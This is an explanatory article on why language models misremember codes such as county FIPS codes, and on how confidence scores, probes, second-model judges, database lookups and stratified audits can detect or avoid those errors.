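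The replacement also has to be believable. Wu and colleagues changed a footballer's birthplace from Simferopol to "Simpsonsopolis". GPT-4o answered Simferopol, although it had answered Kharkiv when given no document. The fake name, or something else in the passage, had apparently helped it retrieve the right one. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses a more careful design, putting a different invented value in each of two copies of a passage. If the output matches the invented value in each copy, chance and memory are very unlikely explanations.

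The third method is to replace real names with made-up ones. *Encode Once, Answer Many* also uses short passages about fictional people, organisations and places, after confirming that the model can't answer the questions without the passages. An article about "Trevane County, Texas" would show whether a model can find a code in the text when it has none to recall. If the article contains no code and the model writes one anyway, the model has either made up the code or taken it from a real county.

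But this tests reading when the model has no relevant memories, so it can't show what the model would do with a famous name. A model could make no errors on Trevane County and still place Paris, Illinois, in France. A test of a new extraction prompt should therefore include altered documents with real names, preferably some that are much better known as the names of other places.

### Training a model not to remember

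Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried to prevent the conflict by keeping facts out of the weights. Before pretraining, a program replaced names in the text with labels such as "Person74", using the same label each time a name recurred in a document, but left numbers unchanged. The training text could therefore still include the number 48453, but usually without the name of the county it identifies.

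The researchers trained pairs of small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on the same text with and without names, then trained each model further on the tasks. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, removing the names lowered average accuracy without a document from 34.1% to 2.9%, but raised the average score from 43.1 to 48.1 when the prompt contained the relevant facts. In a larger run in which the models had to answer from Wikipedia search results, the score on one set of questions rose from 35.7 to 44.9, and the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 11% to 19%.

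The model still learned some facts, because the program missed an estimated 10–13% of names and a description can identify a person without naming them. The method also has to start at the beginning of training. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on text without names, its accuracy without a document fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%.

It is too early to say whether this would work for the models people use. The largest training run used 20 billion tokens, whereas the Qwen3 models were reportedly trained on 36 trillion, or 1,800 times as many. The approach also adds work when the model is used, because a program has to replace the names in each document with labels and restore them in the output. Leaving the real names in lowered the score on a fact-checking test from 93.8 to 89.6.

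For extraction, the main drawback of such a model is that it couldn't recall values missing from the text. It could copy a code from an article, but missing codes would have to come from an official list. It would also lack the knowledge that helps resolve ambiguous names. Given two labels and the words "just south of", it wouldn't confuse Paris, Illinois, with the capital of France, but it couldn't tell that either label stood for a place in Illinois.

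## Can the model's own confidence show which values to trust?

The text can't confirm a recalled code, but the model can provide evidence about whether the code is right, even without an official list. A user can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, look at the probabilities it assigned to the digits, or repeat the request and see whether the answer changes. Anyone running an open-weight model can also examine its hidden states.

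If a model's confidence score is well calibrated, a user can discard every code that scores below the level the job requires. A badly calibrated score can still help if right codes tend to score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right code scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

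A model's confidence can be too high overall and still help show which answers are more likely to be right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a test in which a leading model estimated its chances of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only 10%. Still, it solved 3 of the 8 conjectures it had rated at 80–89% and only 2 of the 42 it had rated at 50–59%. The AUROC was 0.71.

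### Stated confidence

The method that takes the least computation is to add a confidence field, from 0 to 100, next to each value. It uses a few extra tokens and works with any model.

The confidence that models state is usually too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of answers were right. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of a test on life expectancy, they stated 34% confidence when their chance of being right was about 10%. If codes follow the same pattern, stated confidence will be most inflated for places like Loving County, where errors are most likely.

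Newer models vary widely. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some asked for exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book, which is about as hard to work out as a code. The researchers used the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and choosing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with web access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than random choice, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

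A model's stated confidence is hard to use if it is nearly the same for every answer, even after correcting for the average error. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or above. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but only about 82% were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more and was closer to calibrated.

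Small reasoning models have the same problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three of them stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers to maths problems. On eight other sets of mostly factual questions, Qwen3-8B got 45% right. Its confidence was off by 47 percentage points on average, and its AUROC was 0.66.

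Fine-tuning the model on examples with more realistic confidence figures reduced the average gap to 25 points but also lowered the AUROC to 0.61. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate confidence reduced the gap to 18 points and raised the AUROC to 0.71.

### The probability of the digits

A model calculates a probability for every token it writes, so multiplying the probabilities of a code's tokens gives a score for the whole code with almost no extra computation. In the earlier invented example, the score for 48453 was 0.36. This score is more meaningful for a code than for a sentence, because a sentence's probability is low whenever there are many other ways to word it.

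Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers to short trivia questions fairly well. A score based on them had an AUROC of 0.90 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B. For names, dates and citations in long answers, the figures were lower, at 0.76 and 0.71.

Many companies don't give users these probabilities, and extraction can distort them. Blocking "unknown", as in the Loving County example, can make a code look much more likely than it was, so a program should record the probabilities before it blocks anything. Reasoning causes a similar problem, because once a model has written a code in its reasoning, it will probably copy that code into the field with a probability near 1, however uncertain the original choice was.

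### Asking again

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. It requires no access to probabilities, but eight answers cost about eight times as much as one. The temperature also has to be above zero for the answers to vary.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement, stated confidence and a simple average of the two on three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC.

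| Score | Answers sampled | Maths | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence across two answers worked better than using either score alone across eight, so asking twice and requesting a confidence figure each time is a better use of a limited budget. Most of these questions were multiple choice, where wrong answers often match by chance. Agreement may be more informative for codes, because a model guessing among hundreds is less likely to pick the same one twice.

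Ordinary written answers need an extra step because a model can give the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group. The score is

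semantic entropy = −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + …)

Each P is the total probability of the answers in one group. If the probabilities aren't available, the group's share of the answers works about as well.

Suppose a model gives ten answers for Loving County's code: 48301 six times, 48303 three times and 48305 once. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

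Ten identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30. If the model gave 48301 six times and four other codes once each, agreement would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise to 1.23 because the remaining answers are more scattered.

Across 30 combinations of question sets and 2023 models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping.

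For codes, exact matching should replace grouping by meaning. Two different county codes never stand for the same county, but a language model comparing them might treat 48453 and 48451 as equivalent. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, which differs by one character. A string comparison catches such differences with little computation. The program should first remove differences in format, such as a missing "GO:" or the leading zero that spreadsheets often drop from Alabama's codes. Coordinates should be matched within a tolerance instead of exactly.

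### Reading the hidden states

A probe can check for signs of an error while the model is writing, without repeated requests. The features that distinguish known names from unknown ones are one reason to expect such signs. The probe adds very little computation, but it needs labelled answers for training and access to the model's hidden states.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations. They had open-weight models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label each item as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and each item takes its highest token score. Using the highest score suits dates and codes, where one wrong piece makes the whole value wrong.

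On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe detected unsupported items with an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers, scored 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the modified version caught 72% of unsupported ones. The labels were imperfect. In a check with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

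Later work has used probes in training and tried to reduce the compute needed for detection. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes probes that find invented names and then grade the model's corrections, and these grades serve as rewards. The detector in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.755 from a single pass, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy with five samples. The gain is tiny, but the detector doesn't need repeated sampling.

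Misassigned codes may be harder for probes to detect than invented ones. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many false statements link real things incorrectly, so there is no invented item to flag. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on learned associations, and that errors caused by misleading associations produce hidden states much like those of correct recall.

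### Checking a finished statement

The same signals can test a statement that someone else wrote. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine sets of short claims, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland." The checking model received only the claim, without the question or document it came from. To apply this to extraction, a program could turn each field into a sentence such as "The FIPS code of Travis County, Texas, is 48453."

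The researchers also developed INTRA, which combines the hidden states of all the claim's tokens at each of the model's middle layers. A simple classifier estimates from each layer whether the claim is true, and INTRA then combines those estimates. The researchers trained it on one set of claims and tested it on all nine sets, using three open models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. The table shows average AUROC, with GPT-4.1 for comparison.

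| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the claim's tokens | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, after reasoning | 0.72 |
| INTRA | 0.73 |
| Stated confidence, with web search results | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 0.84 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, INTRA matched the search-based method in about a twentieth of the computing time. But on average it was only slightly better than asking the model for a confidence score, and using a stronger model helped much more. Token probability failed on the rarest subjects, where warnings matter most in extraction. None of the nine sets consisted of official codes, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well the methods would check such codes.

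### Keeping the most confident answers

In selective answering, the user sorts the values by the model's confidence, keeps those with the highest scores, and leaves the rest blank or sends them to a person. Plotting the error rate against the share kept shows how many values the user must give up to reach a given accuracy.

The table gives the points of such a curve for 1,000 recalled codes, 300 of which are wrong. All the numbers are illustrative.

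| Share kept | Wrong codes kept | Error rate | Right codes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 30% | 0 |
| 80% | 150 | 19% | 50 |
| 60% | 60 | 10% | 160 |
| 40% | 20 | 5% | 320 |
| 20% | 4 | 2% | 504 |

Dropping the lowest-scoring fifth of the codes is worthwhile, since it removes half the errors and only 50 right codes. Getting the error rate down to 5% means losing 320 of the 700 right codes. The scores in this example have an AUROC of about 0.85, which is better than most measured on real questions, so the error rate would often fall more slowly in practice. With random scores, it would stay at about 30% whatever share of the codes the user kept.

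On SimpleQA, Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a probe's score for a token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model tried to answer about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds improved accuracy, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half the right answers, which the researchers considered too great a loss for practical use.

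Unless the scores are well calibrated, someone has to look up the right codes for a sample before choosing a cutoff. The sample should contain the same mix of places as the real job, because a cutoff chosen on large counties may let through many errors on small ones. The sample also has to be fairly large, because even if none of 100 kept codes is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

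### When the same error comes back every time

Agreement, like Bombieri and colleagues' stability test, measures how stable an answer is. Wrong answers can also be stable, as Gemini's were for the monument in Innsbruck.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much repeated errors weaken each method. They asked a question 15 times and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning as the model's default answer. They then tested how well each method separated right answers from repeated errors, and right answers from errors that varied. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

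| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fell from one of the better methods to slightly worse than chance. It had to fail here because an error that the model repeats every time gets the best possible score. The probe also lost accuracy but remained useful.

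Larger models have the same problem. Among Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, varying errors became much less common as size increased, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

Codes give a model many chances to repeat an error. A model that leaves out Kalawao, for example, could give Kauai the same wrong code on every attempt. In the selective answering example, suppose the user sorted the codes by agreement and the top 200 included 20 wrong codes that never varied. Those 20 alone would give the top 200 a 10% error rate.

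### A second model as judge

A second model can catch a repeated error if it doesn't make the same one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a repeated error. This is why adding a probe on another model helped.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The 60% is so much higher than the 9.6% partly because it excludes every question that either model got right.

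Shared errors can make a match between two models much less convincing. Suppose, for illustration, that each model gets 70% of codes right, independently of the other. Both are right for 49% of codes and both are wrong for 9%. If they never gave the same wrong code, every match would be right. If they gave the same wrong code in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, matching wrong codes would make up 5.4% of the total, and the share of matches that were wrong would be

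5.4 / (49 + 5.4) ≈ 10%

The problem remains if the second model judges the first model's code instead of supplying its own. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judge passed wrong answers that matched its own mistakes and failed right answers to questions it had got wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

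A panel of judges is only a partial remedy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, r was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges. Each was right 91–93% of the time when choosing the better of two responses, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

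Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent but not always more accurate. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. A panel of just the three strong models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time.

Different models make some of the same errors on codes, as with 84120 in Soroush and colleagues' test, and many of these errors probably come from the same training text. For example, several models could give the old county code for Hartford, and a judge model trained on the same old tables would probably accept it.

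## How can a recalled value be checked against outside sources?

Comparing a code with the current official list can expose an error that several models share, such as Hartford's old county code. Easier comparisons each miss some errors. The table lists five, roughly from weakest to strongest, with example codes a model might give for Travis County, Texas.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
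|---|---|---|
| Format | 4845, which lacks a digit | 48454, which no county has |
| Existence in the official list | 48454 | 48451, Tom Green County |
| Agreement between fields | 01001, an Alabama code, in a Texas record | 48451 |
| Official name compared with the text | 48451 | A place with the same name in another state |
| Agreement of independent sources | A wrong match in one source | A mistake that all the sources share |

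The order is only rough, because a stronger check doesn't always include the weaker ones. For example, the invented code 48454 agrees with the state field because it starts with 48.

### Format and existence

A format check tests only the number and kind of characters, so it adds nothing when the schema already enforces the format, for example by requiring five digits. Checking is more useful for codes with a check digit. A program can recalculate the last digit of a SNOMED CT code from the others, and a random string of digits would pass about one time in ten. County FIPS codes, Gene Ontology codes and ICD-10 codes have no check digit.

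Searching the official list for the code catches every invented one. How much this helps depends on what share of the errors are invented, which Bombieri and colleagues measured. At the rates they found for GPT-4 on ICD-10, 10,000 answers would divide up like this:

- 3,749 codes are right and 6,251 are wrong
- about 30% of the wrong codes, or 1,887, are invented, and the check rejects them
- the other 4,364 wrong codes are real codes for other conditions, and the check accepts them

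The accuracy among accepted codes is therefore

3,749 / (3,749 + 4,364) ≈ 46%

The check removes nearly 1,900 errors without losing one right code, and more than half of the remaining codes are still wrong. The same calculation works for any check that never rejects a right answer. If a is the accuracy beforehand and c is the share of errors that the check catches, then

accuracy among accepted codes = a / (1 − c(1 − a))

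Discarding invented answers raises GPT-4's accuracy on the Gene Ontology only from 12.7% to 13.6%, because just 7.6% of its errors were invented. That gain is hardly worth the effort. For the ICD-10 codes, a check would have to catch and discard about 97% of the errors for the remaining codes to be 95% accurate.

The same is largely true of newer models. Born and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy at 45%, using an answer key made partly by software. Rejecting the codes they couldn't find in the US edition of SNOMED CT would raise that to 52%.

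The choice of list also matters. Bombieri and colleagues asked only for the shorter ICD-10 codes, but they counted a code as invented only if it appeared nowhere in the full classification. A program that accepted only the shorter codes would also have caught any longer codes. Similarly, a list of Texas codes catches more errors in Texas records than a national list. A list can also be out of date. One from before 2022 would reject 09110, the new code for the region around Hartford, and accept 09003, the code it replaced.

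Another simple check is to look for repeated codes, which needs no list. If a model gives the same code for two different terms, at least one answer is wrong. GPT-4 gave 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 Gene Ontology terms, so at least 30,546 of its answers (71%) had to be wrong. The repetition doesn't show which answer, if any, is right. The check is also less useful for flood records, because many of them will correctly share one county's code.

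### Agreement between fields

Some errors show up only when a program compares two fields. In *A System for Name and Address Parsing with Large Language Models*, Tarannum, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 divide names and addresses into 17 fields, then applied fixed rules to the result. Some rules apply to a single field, such as one that rejects a ZIP code containing a letter and one that changes the direction "N.E." to "NE". Others compare fields, so if a record has the ZIP code 02139 and the state CA, the program flags the conflict and suggests either changing the state to Massachusetts or checking the ZIP code again.

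The rules are a good illustration, but the accuracy figures are inconsistent. Tarannum and colleagues report that 99.8% of rows were entirely right. Their breakdown by confidence gives an accuracy of 99.9% for 78% of the records, 97.8% for 18% and 89.2% for the remaining 4%. The weighted average is 99.1%, which would imply more than four times as many errors as the 99.8% figure.

If a record pairs ZIP code 02139 with CA, at least one field is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. The check also misses a wrong ZIP code from the right state. Comparing the first two digits of a county code with the state has the same limitation. When GPT-4 got billing codes wrong, the first few characters were usually still right. If models make similar mistakes in county codes, most of the errors would pass this check.

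Coordinates allow a stronger test, because a program can find the county whose boundary contains the point and compare it with the county code. The point 30.33, −97.78 is in Travis County, so it would conflict with the code 48451. A longitude missing its minus sign would put the point outside every county in Texas.

Agreement between fields is weaker evidence when one model filled them all in. GPT-4 put Champaign in Illinois even when the text pointed to Ohio. A record based on that mistake could have Illinois as the state, 17019 as the code and a point in the middle of Champaign County, Illinois, so all three fields would agree even though they were wrong.

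### Looking up the name

A program can catch a misassigned code by looking it up in the official list and comparing the listed name with the name in the text. The list gives Tom Green County for 48451, but the article is about Travis County, so the code is wrong. If the article makes clear which place it means, this comparison can in principle catch every invented or misassigned code.

The name has to come from the list, because asking the model what its own code stands for would test its recall again. Models are also usually worse at recalling a name from a code than a code from a name.

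Comparing names is harder than comparing codes, because the text may not use the official name. An exact comparison rejects the right code when a reporter spells a county differently from the list or a doctor describes a condition in other words. A loose comparison accepts some wrong codes, especially those for terms with similar names, which GPT-4 often gave for the Gene Ontology. Even an exact match may not be enough. Illinois and Ohio each have a Champaign County, so the program has to compare the state as well.

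By this point the recalled code is nearly redundant. A program that can find 48451 in the list and read off "Tom Green County, Texas" can just as easily find "Travis County, Texas" and read off 48453. If the recalled code matches the result of the lookup, the record is the same as it would have been without the model's answer. If they differ, the looked-up code is usually the one to keep. (The disagreement may still be worth a look, because it can mean that the name was ambiguous and the program chose the wrong row.)

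So a complete check needs the official list, and anyone who has the list can look up the code in it. The weaker checks make sense for existing records or for a first look at a model's output. For a new system, it is usually better to ask the model only for the place and look up the code in a database.

### The model reads and the database supplies the code

This division of labour already works on a large scale. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, records affected places as free text, with inconsistent spelling and with provinces, towns and villages mixed together. Ronco, Delforge and colleagues (2025), in *Subnational Geocoding of Global Disasters Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o each description and the country, along with one worked example. The model had to return the places as JSON at up to three levels, such as state, county and town. The instructions allowed it to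 correct small typing errors but not to add any place that wasn't in the description. The model supplied no codes, boundaries or coordinates.

A program then looked for each place in three databases separately:

- In GADM, the database of administrative boundaries, it matched the state first and then searched for the county only within that state. It accepted names with a similarity score of at least 85 out of 100.
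- In OpenStreetMap, it searched for the place together with the larger area that contains it.
- In Wikidata, it looked for entries with the right name in the right country and, where it could, chose the one nearest to the larger area.

All three searches use the larger area to avoid matching places with the same name elsewhere. Given "Champaign" and "Ohio", they would probably not look in Illinois.

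Each location then got a reliability score from 0 to 4. The score depends on which databases contain the place, how much the GADM and OpenStreetMap boundaries overlap, and whether the Wikidata location falls inside them. A low score is a reason for a person to look at that record first, but it doesn't mean the location is wrong, because a small place may be missing from two of the databases.

The pipeline found locations for 14,215 disasters between 2000 and 2024, or 92% of those with any description of the place. EM-DAT's staff had already mapped about half of the records by hand, so Ronco and colleagues could compare the results. They found that 2.1% of the areas from GADM and 2.4% of those from OpenStreetMap lay entirely outside the hand-mapped area for the same disaster. The figure was 12.0% for Wikidata, which often gives a single point instead of a boundary, and 5.6% for an older dataset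 that people had partly matched by hand.

The size and shape of the areas agreed less well. The median overlap between the pipeline's GADM areas for a disaster and the hand-mapped ones was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is an exact match, compared with 0.80 for the older dataset. Some of the mismatch may be due to boundaries that changed between editions or to mistakes in the hand-made maps.

Agreement among three databases is better evidence than agreement among three models trained on much the same web pages. But the three database searches were not fully independent, since they all started from GPT-4o's reading of the description. If GPT-4o assigned a town to the wrong province, all three databases could return the same wrong town.

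Andreozzi and colleagues also used a database to geocode their disaster reports, and they audited a random sample of 75 places that the search service had matched. The service had found the right place in 74 cases, but in 16 of those the mapped area was too large, too small or otherwise wrong. Both the location and the extent were correct for the other 58 places (77% of the sample). Because the sample was small, the true share of completely wrong places could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7.2%.

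Some problems in this pipeline began before the search. GPT-5 gave the Motagua Fault as the only location of an earthquake, although a fault is where the shaking starts and not necessarily where it does damage. It also returned phrases such as "Texas–Louisiana border area", which may be faithful to the report but aren't in a gazetteer. One record of an earthquake in Armenia listed both the town of Spitak and the whole country, so the same event would appear on a map at two very different sizes. GPT-5 extracted places less accurately than other fields, with an F1 score of 66.3 for places when the names had to match exactly, compared with 92.2 for the type of hazard.

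In medical coding, a search engine can serve the same purpose as a gazetteer. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* tested 33 models with search results containing real codes in the prompt. Invented codes nearly disappeared for most of the models, and most chose only codes from the results. A model could still choose a real code that doesn't fit the patient, which a list can't prevent. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that follows the official guidelines for human coders and covers all of ICD-10, more than 70,000 codes. It had the best results at the time on rare diagnoses. Classifiers trained on labelled notes were still better on common codes, but they can assign only the codes they were trained on.

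### When recall is still useful

A database search can't find a place by a name that the database doesn't contain. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) includes 12 questions that use such names for places in West Lafayette, Indiana, the home of Purdue University. One asks where "the Boilermakers" play football. Another mentions "PMU", short for Purdue Memorial Union, which OpenStreetMap lists as Purdue Student Union. GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, had tools for searching the map but had to work out what to search for. It scored 95.8% with little reasoning and 100% with more, but the set is so small that the difference is only two answers.

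Here the program treats the recalled value as a candidate and uses the database to check whether it is right. A wrong candidate wastes one search, provided that the program checks the result. The same approach can work for codes. If a doctor's wording resembles none of the official descriptions, a model can suggest a few codes from memory, and a program can fetch their official descriptions to compare with the note. This makes better use of recall than training the model on the code list, which barely worked for phenotype codes in Pericharla and colleagues' test.

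Some values have no official list to check them against. Varga, Kollányi and Wachs (2026), in *Catch-Up and Come Home*, studied migration among software developers using public profiles on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Users can type anything in the location field, including jokes and fictional places. To turn these entries into countries, the researchers built a dictionary of 1.2 million different strings with the help of a language model and web search. A model's general knowledge is a sensible place to start here, because no published table covers such entries.

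Recall may also be enough when an approximate answer will do, such as the position of a point on a small world map. Some claims, including many that GPT-5-mini made about obscure subjects, may have no reference that could confirm or refute them.

### Errors that lookups introduce

The main part of *LimoBench* shows how much a database can help. It has 70 questions about places in West Lafayette, such as the coordinates of a gym, the cycling distance between two buildings or the five supermarkets nearest to a school. Without tools, GPT-6 Luna scored 3.1%, and more reasoning raised this only to 4.3%. The best model without tools, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%. With tools that searched a map database, GPT-6 Luna scored 99.3%, though each answer cost 2.2 times as much and took 0.2 seconds longer.

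The contrast slightly overstates the advantage of lookup over recall. Coordinates counted as right only within 50 metres, and many questions were about routes or distances that no one would expect a model to have memorized. The answer key came from the same OpenStreetMap data that the tools searched, so the 99.3% shows that the model could use the database correctly. If a shop had closed or moved since the map was last updated, the outdated answer would still have counted as right.

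Models differ in how well they use tools. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, scored 73.6% with the same tools and averaged more than one failed tool call for every two questions. The design of the tools also mattered. GPT-6 Luna scored only 50.8% and 75.8% with two other sets of map tools, mainly because those sets had no direct way to do some of the tasks.

A successful search for the wrong thing is more troublesome than a failed call, which produces an error message. In two of three attempts at one question, GPT-6 Luna searched for a category of business by name instead of by the map's category tag, so it started from the wrong set of places. In two other answers, it worked out a direction using the wrong Starbucks branch. Each time, the database returned a real place with a valid identifier, which is the same problem as a misassigned code.

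Searching by meaning can produce much larger errors. When Horde-Vo and colleagues matched passages to a gazetteer of about 51,000 places by similarity alone, the average error ranged from about 1,200 to 5,600 km, depending on the encoder, the descriptions and the collection of texts. In one example, the search ranked Nelson, in New Zealand, and Austria above New South Wales and Tasmania for a query about Australia. A standard keyword search was also unreliable, with average errors of 2,400 to 4,700 km.

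When the search chose the country first, then the province and then the district, one encoder put 91% of places from news stories about disease outbreaks in the right country, up from 53%. The share it put within 161 km of the right location rose from 29% to 53%, but this second share fell for many other combinations of encoder and texts. The researchers had deliberately made the test hard by removing the smallest places from the gazetteer, so the best available answer was often a district whose centre might be some distance away. Still, a county code requires the exact county, and a search that misses by 161 km will often return a different one. When the text gives a full official name, matching the name within the right state is the better method.

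A lookup can also fail because the model recalls the wrong place to look. In *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) gave models financial research questions and tools for searching the web and company filings, then checked whether each web page a model tried to open was on a site that had appeared in its earlier searches. For Claude Fable 5, 26.7% of the pages were on sites that had not appeared, so the model was apparently supplying those addresses from memory. The rate was about half as high for Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and below 5% for all the other models. Gemini 3.6 Flash tried 1,093 pages, all on sites from its earlier searches.

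Recalled addresses failed significantly more often than those found by searching. Some didn't exist, while others led to real pages that block automated visitors, so not every failure was an error of memory. Fable 5 got the best score of the models with these tools despite recalling addresses. A web address is one of the safer things to recall, because opening it shows at once whether it exists. But if the page doesn't load, the model may fill in the figure from memory. A program can guard against this by accepting a looked-up value only if it appears in what the tool returned.

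### Auditing a sample

Every method so far leaves some errors, and researchers usually estimate how many by checking a random sample by independent means. To check their dictionary of locations, Varga and colleagues drew 1,000 different strings at random and had a language model name the country for each one. They kept the audit blind by showing the model only the string, so that the dictionary's answer could not influence it, and compared the two answers afterwards.

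The two agreed on 97.6% of the strings, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate was 1.6% to 3.6%. Weighted by the number of people who used each string, agreement was 99.7%, because the errors were mostly in rare strings. The weighted figure is the one needed for counting developers by country, but the unweighted figure matters more for reusing the dictionary on new data, where other rare strings will turn up.

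In all the remaining errors, the string didn't name a real place, and the program had taken the country from the user's linked Stack Overflow profile. Some of those countries may well have been right for the user, but the auditor had only the string to judge by.

The audit may also have missed errors. A language model helped build the dictionary and a language model checked it, so a mistake that both made would have passed. Ambiguous names are a problem even for a perfect auditor. The dictionary assigns "georgia" to the country instead of the US state, and other evidence about the users favors the country by about two to one, which implies that roughly a third of the people who wrote only "georgia" were assigned to the wrong country. An auditor who sees only the word and picks the more common meaning will mark the entry correct. For extraction, the auditor should see the whole article, and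 preferably an official list as well.

Because errors are concentrated in rare cases, a simple random sample can easily miss them. Suppose a file has 10,000 flood records, of which 9,500 are from well-known counties, where 1% of the codes are wrong, and 500 are from obscure counties, where 20% are wrong. The obscure counties then account for 100 of the 195 errors. A random sample of 200 records would contain about ten from obscure counties, and the chance that all ten would be right is about one in nine.

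It is better to sample the two groups separately. With 100 records from each, the auditor would expect to find about 20 errors among the obscure counties and could see where the problem was. The error rate for the whole file then has to take account of the size of each group:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

Simply pooling the 200 records would give about 10.5%, because obscure counties make up half of the sample but only 5% of the file.

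An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks all come out right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest error rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the codes are wrong. This applies only to the group sampled, so 300 clean records from large counties are no evidence about Loving County. It also assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who notices 80% of them needs 375 clean checks for the same confidence. To show that fewer than one code in a thousand is wrong, even a perfect auditor would need about 3,000 clean checks, nearly as many as there are counties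 in the United States.
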